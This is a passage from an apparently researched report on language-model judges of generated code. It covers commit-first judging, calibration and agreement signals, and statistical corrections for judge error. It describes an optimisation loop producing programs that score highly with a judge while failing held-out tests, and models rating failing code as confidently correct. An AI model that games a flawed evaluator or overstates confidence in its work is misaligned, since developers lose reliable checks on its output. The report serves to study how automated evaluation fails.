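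On duration parsing, the commit-first judge's own solution accepted malformed text that it should have rejected. As a result, a program with the same fault matched the judge's solution better than a correct program did. In one run, the final programs had an average score of 0.99 and passed exactly the same share of held-out checks as the judge's solution. The standard judge had let the programs recover from their faults on this task, but the commit-first judge rewarded them for sharing its fault.

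The other commit-first run ended with better programs than the judge's own solution, so a wrong solution doesn't always prevent the loop from improving on it. Only one run supports Gozel's claim that commit-first judging can lock in a judge's error. Gozel also didn't publish the prompts, so it is unclear how closely a program had to match the judge's solution.

### Checks on the held-out tests

These counts are only as reliable as the held-out tests. Gozel tried the tests on 16 deliberately broken programs, and they caught 15. The one they missed rearranged its input list. One check was meant to detect this, but it used a list that was already sorted, so rearranging it made no difference.

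Two of the 13 held-out checks required something that the task descriptions didn't mention. One, on interval merging, was the check that missed the rearranged list. The other, on duration parsing, required a particular error for inputs that aren't text. Gozel found both after the runs and retested every stored program without them. None of the counts of high-scoring failures changed. But every interval-merging program had passed that task's unjustified check, so removing it lowers the average share of held-out checks passed from 68% to 52% in one standard run and from 67% to 51% in the other.

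The effective sample is also much smaller than the number of programs. The 96 programs in a run are related because each batch after the first builds on two earlier programs. A fault that 90 of them share may have come from a single mistake, so the two runs are closer to two observations than to 192. Gozel used only four tasks, one model to write the programs and one family of judges. The rule Gozel set in advance for choosing tasks would have excluded all four, one because it was too easy and three because their held-out tests were too coarse. Gozel reported all four anyway and called the rule a design error.

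Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The programs' records and the tests are public, so others can check the counts.

### Solving a task and judging it

Gozel also tried a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on interval merging. With the standard configuration, 4 of the 96 programs were high-scoring failures, and all the final programs were correct. This was a single run, but the number of high-scoring failures was far below Opus 4.8's 90 and 93.

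To find out why, Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and ran the solutions on the held-out tests. This cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus.

| Judge | Interval merging solved | Duration parsing solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Opus's wrong solutions to interval merging contained versions of the same mistake about touching intervals, which explains why it praised the faulty condition. Neither judge solved duration parsing, the task on which commit-first judging made Opus's results worse.

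Three attempts are too few for a reliable solving rate. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The low rate is also hard to reconcile with the success of commit-first judging on interval merging, which probably required Opus to commit to a correct solution in both runs. If Opus solved the task only a third of the time, this would happen one time in nine. Another pair of runs might well have kept the extra "+ 1".

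The check also requires trusted tests, which could replace the judge on the same task. The check would be more useful if results on a few tested tasks predicted the judge's performance on similar tasks without tests. Gozel's results give some reason to doubt that they would, since Haiku solved one of two small tasks every time and never solved the other.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe the link between solving and judging mathematically. They assume that a judge without a reference solves the task itself and approves a candidate if the two answers agree. Let *c* be the chance that the judge's answer is right, and let ρ be the chance that it makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate. The judge then approves correct candidates at rate *c* and wrong ones at rate ρ, so:

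Youden's index = *c* − ρ

Suppose a judge solves 70% of tasks. If it never makes the same mistake as a candidate, it approves 70% of the correct candidates and none of the wrong ones. If it makes the same mistake as 30% of the wrong candidates, it approves those too, and its index falls from 70 points to 40.

Zhou gives a related limit for commit-first judging. If the judge's answer is independent of the candidate and the two must match exactly, the false approval rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate, because the judge approves a wrong answer only when its own answer is wrong too. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the mathematics problems, so the limit was 7%, and the measured false approval rate was 1.2%. The limit applies to the average over many problems, so if the judge has committed to a wrong answer on one problem, a loop can keep producing programs that match it, and the judge will approve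 them all.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer or family, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are both Claude models, which could have contributed to the result on interval merging, but Haiku 4.5 is also a Claude model and rejected the faulty code.

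A model that can solve a task can still judge answers to it poorly when given an ordinary prompt. *S2J* (2025) reports that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve, as GPT-4o did with other models' programs in CodeJudge-Eval. In *Do Before You Judge*, solving and judging ability were weakly correlated across 11 models on non-programming tasks. The correlation rose by an average of 0.35 when each judge used its own answer as the reference. A check of solving ability should therefore predict the results of commit-first judging better than those of ordinary judging.

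Chen and colleagues also tested judges in a loop that revised an AI agent's written instructions. They first measured whether each judge's scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The one judge that clearly passed this check never accepted a harmful revision, though it rejected 44% of the useful ones. The judges that failed it accepted 33% of harmful revisions on factual questions and 50% on mathematics. Each result comes from only two or three runs, and none of the tasks involved code.

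### What evaluation frameworks provide

Many developers start with the judge prompts that come with an evaluation framework. Gozel surveyed 27 default configurations from eight frameworks: DeepEval, Ragas, Promptfoo, OpenAI Evals, Braintrust autoevals, LangChain, Arize Phoenix and MLflow. Three were for subjective tasks that have no answer to commit to. The other 24 counted as commit-first only if they made the judge state its own answer before the comparison and decide whether to accept a response by checking if it matched that answer.

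None of the 24 did so. All gave the judge the question and the candidate in a single prompt and asked for an overall verdict. Thirteen also included a reference answer, which is a different kind of help.

Nine configurations told the judge to work through the problem step by step when it could already see the candidate solution. They share an unusual typo, which shows that they derive from one original prompt. Gozel calls this approach ineffective because it resembles the prompt Zhou's judge was using when it approved 72% of wrong answers. That judge was a small model grading mathematics answers that another copy of it had learned to make convincing, so the figure doesn't show how often a stronger judge would approve faulty code under these nine configurations.

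The survey covers specific versions of the default prompts, which developers often change. A developer can add the commit-first step to any of them, but the judge then has to solve each task.

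## Whether a judge's confidence predicts the test result

Besides a verdict, a judge can give a probability that a program will pass its tests. If nearly every program given a high probability did pass, a developer could accept those programs and test or read only the rest. This works only if the judge discriminates well, meaning that it gives passing programs higher probabilities than failing ones. A judge can be well calibrated on average, meaning that its probabilities match how often programs pass, and still be useless for sorting programs.

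### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 programs and gives each one a 90%, 70% or 30% chance of passing.

| Stated confidence | Programs | Programs that pass | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 350 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 20 points |
| 30% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 10 points |

The judge is overconfident at all three levels. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of programs at each level:

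ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18

Judges state many different probabilities, so researchers usually divide the scale into ten bins and compare the average confidence with the pass rate in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of programs in each bin. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated judge and 0.8 for a judge that is certain every program will pass when only 20% do.

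The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. A confidence of 90% contributes 0.01 if the program passes and 0.81 if it fails. The overconfident judge scores 0.246.

Another judge could give all 1,000 programs a 54% chance of passing, which is their overall pass rate. Its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.248, almost the same as the overconfident judge's. But its confidence would give a developer no reason to accept one program over another.

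The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a judge's confidence separates passing programs from failing ones. It is the chance that a random passing program gets a higher confidence than a random failing one, with ties counting as half. The overconfident judge's AUROC is 0.70, while the constant judge's is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Overconfidence is easy to correct with enough test results. Changing the three confidence levels to 70%, 50% and 20% would lower the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.212. The AUROC would stay at 0.70 because the order of the programs would not change. Platt scaling makes this kind of correction with a smooth S-shaped curve.

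If the original scores contain little information, the curve can give nearly every program the same probability. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports this problem for five models when the score was the average probability of the words and symbols in the revised code. That study compares the code with a known revision instead of running tests, but with either method, ECE can be low even when the probabilities barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

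### Models that rate their own code

*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. The models wrote code for 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL tasks. Each confidence score was for the model's own code, so the results don't directly measure how well a judge rates code it didn't write.

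The researchers compared several signals, including these five:

- **Stated confidence:** the model chooses one of six levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
- **Probability of "True":** the model classifies its program as correct or incorrect, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True".
- **Token probability:** the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to each token as it wrote the program.
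- **Least certain token:** how strongly the model favoured one token over the alternatives at the point where it was least certain.
- **Agreement:** the model writes ten more programs for the same task, and the score is high if most of them do the same thing.

For the agreement score, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the programs without running them and grouped those it considered equivalent. Later execution checks confirmed 93% to 97% of its judgments that programs were equivalent.

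The table averages the paper's results over the five models. Each entry is AUROC (higher is better) / ECE (lower is better).

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.48 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.80 / 0.21 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.43 |
| Token probability | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.41 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Least certain token | 0.78 / 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.68 / 0.15 |
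| Agreement | 0.85 / 0.07 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.12 |

Agreement sorted programs better than the other signals in all three languages, though no signal worked well in Java. The probability of "True" sorted programs better than stated confidence did, even though both came from asking the model about its own code. This may be partly because stated confidence used a six-level scale, which leaves many programs tied.

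A low ECE can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro's token probability had an ECE of only 0.015 in Python, but its AUROC was 0.58, barely better than guessing. The ECE was low because about 91% of the model's Python programs passed and its token probabilities happened to average about the same. In SQL, only 45% of its programs passed but the probabilities stayed high, so the ECE rose to 0.52.

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos found models to be much more overconfident in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (June 2026). They had three models write Python programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks, then asked each model in a separate request to estimate the probability that its program was functionally correct. The expected calibration error, nearly all of it due to overconfidence, was 0.55 to 0.59 for GPT-4o mini, 0.42 to 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 0.77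 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

The researchers also counted confident failures, which are programs that failed their tests after the model had given them at least an 80% chance of being correct. At a temperature of 0.4, these made up 63% of all programs for GPT-4o mini, 45% for Gemini and 82% for Qwen. Their share of the failing programs alone must be at least as high, so a developer who accepted every program rated 80% or higher would have approved at least 63% of GPT-4o mini's failing programs.

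Siddiq and colleagues obtained an ECE of almost 0 in one condition, but only because they used the test results to set the confidence. The model wrote 20 programs per task, and they gave each program a confidence equal to the share of the 20 that passed. If 5 passed, all 20 got a confidence of 25%, which matches the pass rate exactly but doesn't help anyone find the 5 that work.

### Log-probability and explicit verdicts

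A model's token probabilities can also help it judge code that it didn't write. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the program given the task, so the model doesn't need to state a verdict.

*Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared log-probability with explicit quality ratings on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. Judges giving explicit ratings, especially larger models, did well on model-generated programs but failed to distinguish correct reference solutions from copies with a minimal fault. Log-probability did worse on the generated programs but was consistently higher for the correct solution than for its faulty copy.

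A solution and its near-copy have almost the same length, names and structure, so a difference in their probabilities comes mostly from the altered part. Two independent solutions can differ in all of these respects, and a correct program may be improbable only because its author chose an unusual method. Familiarity with HumanEval's published solutions may also have helped.

The explicit judges failed on near-copies, which seems to conflict with the experiments by Jin and Chen and by Mahmud, where judges rejected most injected bugs. Those judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, while Fedrushkov's gave quality ratings, and a small fault may not lower a rating that also reflects how well the program suits the task. The experiments also used different judges and different faults.

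Log-probability works for comparing a correct program with a near-copy, but this doesn't provide a rule for approving a single program. A developer usually doesn't have the correct version to compare against, so someone would have to choose a minimum probability that works for programs of every length and style.

### Agreement among sampled programs

Anyone who can run the code can measure agreement between programs without a judge. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) had each of 16 models write ten programs per task. They then ran random pairs of these programs on 1,000 generated inputs, without supplying the correct outputs.

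If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of this is no more than the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong, so:

disagreement rate ≤ 2 × error rate

If random pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, their outputs must be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. This assumes that each input has only one correct output. If a task accepts any ordering of a list, two correct programs can disagree.

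Valentin and colleagues found disagreement between programs on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which the model had made some error. They describe this as finding about two thirds of incorrect programs, but the percentages are of tasks, not programs. A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong.

Even on tasks where the researchers found no disagreement between the programs, 19% of outputs were wrong for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. This method misses mistakes that all the programs share. If all ten programs for Gozel's interval-merging task had contained the extra "+ 1", they would all have turned (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4), and comparing them would have shown no disagreement.

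Writing more programs per task makes it more likely that one will differ. With GPT-4o, writing ten programs instead of two raised the detection rate from 40% to 72% on MBPP and from 33% to 70% on HumanEval. Fifty programs raised it to about 81% on both, but that meant generating five times as many programs. A higher temperature also helped, but it makes programs more varied and can introduce new errors, so some of the extra detections may be mistakes that a lower temperature would have avoided.

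Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, examined the mistakes that remain. For each LiveCodeBench task, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, each wrote 50 programs. GPT-4o also wrote test inputs, without expected outputs. The researchers ran all 100 programs on these inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs. The confidence score was the share of programs in the largest group.

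That group was wrong on about half of the 212 tasks that had a single correct answer. The paper's totals imply the following causes:

| Problem with the largest group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Too slow for the time limit | 52 |
| Incomplete program or one-line slip | 22 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 |
| Missed a constraint in the task | 14 |

The method compares outputs and ignores running time, so slow programs can still agree perfectly. Random mistakes usually produce different outputs, so they seldom form a large group. Misreading the task is more dangerous because many programs can share the same wrong interpretation. On HumanEval, four wrong answers had high confidence, all because the models misunderstood the task. After the researchers added a clarifying sentence to each task, the models solved all four with high confidence.

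### Raising the threshold

A developer who wants fewer false approvals can demand a higher confidence before accepting a program. For the overconfident judge in the first example, the choices are:

| Approve at | Failing programs approved | Passing programs rejected | Failing share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 100% | 0% | 46% |
| 70% or more | 65% | 7% | 38% |
| 90% or more | 33% | 35% | 30% |

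Raising the confidence threshold for approval from 70% to 90% halves the false approval rate, but the judge then rejects about a third of the working programs. This tradeoff depends on discrimination, which is how well the judge's confidence separates working programs from failing ones. Calibration matters when the developer has no test results and must choose a threshold from the stated probabilities. If this judge were well calibrated, one in ten of the programs it approves with 90% confidence would fail, but three in ten do.

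Agreement can support a much stricter threshold. On the 212 LiveCodeBench tasks, Ravuri and Amarasinghe's method could answer 36.8% with an error rate of about 2%, or 15.6% with no observed errors. Without any threshold, about 65% of the models' programs were wrong. These thresholds left most tasks unanswered, including many that the models could solve.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same tasks they measured errors on. They also excluded seven tasks with more than one valid output, and including them lowers the share answered at the 2% level from 36.8% to 31.1%. The result of no errors covers only 33 tasks, and a true error rate of 9% would still produce no errors in a sample that small about one time in twenty.

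### Vetoes by a minority of judges

With several judges, a developer can raise the threshold by letting a few of them overrule the rest. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* with 14 models released between 2023 and 2025. The models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged one another's feedback and their own. Human experts decided which comments by six of the models were valid, so the labels are human ratings of feedback rather than test results.

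Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but also more than 75% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching invalid comments but still approved 46.5% of them. It also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, the most of any judge.

A majority vote of the 14 judges hardly helped because most of them made the same error. It approved about 81% of the invalid comments. When four rejections were enough to veto a comment, the panel approved 69% of the invalid comments and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones.

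The main measure was how accurately each method estimated the share of a model's comments that were valid. The table gives the largest error for any of the six models.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Least accurate single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges | 2.8 points |
| Regression | 1.2 points |

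A veto that misses 69% of invalid comments can still estimate the share of valid comments accurately if its wrong approvals and wrong rejections nearly cancel out. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so out of every 1,000, the panel would wrongly approve about 52 and wrongly reject about 42. Its estimate would be off by only 1 percentage point. If half of the comments were invalid, the panel would approve 82% of all comments at the same error rates.

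The researchers used the human labels to choose the number of vetoes, and a set with more failures would probably need a different number. This makes the veto hard to transfer to program testing, where failures are often much more common.

### Correcting an estimated pass rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for a change in the share of failing programs. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, it starts from the two ways in which a judge comes to approve a program:

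share approved = passing share × (1 − false rejection rate) + failing share × false approval rate

The passing share is the difference between the share approved and the false approval rate, divided by Youden's index. The failing share is 1 minus the passing share.

For example, suppose a developer has trusted test results for 100 passing and 100 failing programs. The judge approves 90 of the passing programs and 40 of the failing ones, so its false rejection rate is 10% and its false approval rate is 40%. It then approves 62% of a new batch. The estimated share of the new batch that passes the tests is (0.62 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.10), or 44%.

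A sample of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 40 approvals out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the false approval rate runs from about 31% to 50%. The estimated passing share would be 53% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval for the passing share that accounts for this uncertainty, and a method for choosing which programs to label to narrow it.

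A judge that is poor at telling passing programs from failing ones has a low Youden's index, which makes the corrected estimate of the passing share much less certain. Halving the index roughly doubles the margin of error. The estimate can even be impossible. For example, if a judge approves 95% of passing programs and 85% of failing ones, and then approves 84% of a new batch, the corrected passing share is −10%.

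The regression method in *Beyond Consensus* applies the same equation to 14 judges and 14 models that wrote feedback, using the approval rates for all 196 pairs at once. It estimates 42 unknowns, which are the share of valid feedback from each model and two error rates for each judge. Approval rates alone can't determine these values, because good feedback and lenient judges both lead to high approval. Jain and colleagues therefore included human labels for five models' feedback, which took about 200 hours of work and brought the largest error down to 1.2 points.

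The regression assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model it is judging, but Li found that judges approved a larger share of the failing patches from more capable agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two different models can bias the comparison between them, especially when Youden's index is small. Labeling more of the old model's outputs gives a more precise estimate of the judge's error rates on that model, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the judge's error rates on the new model may be different.
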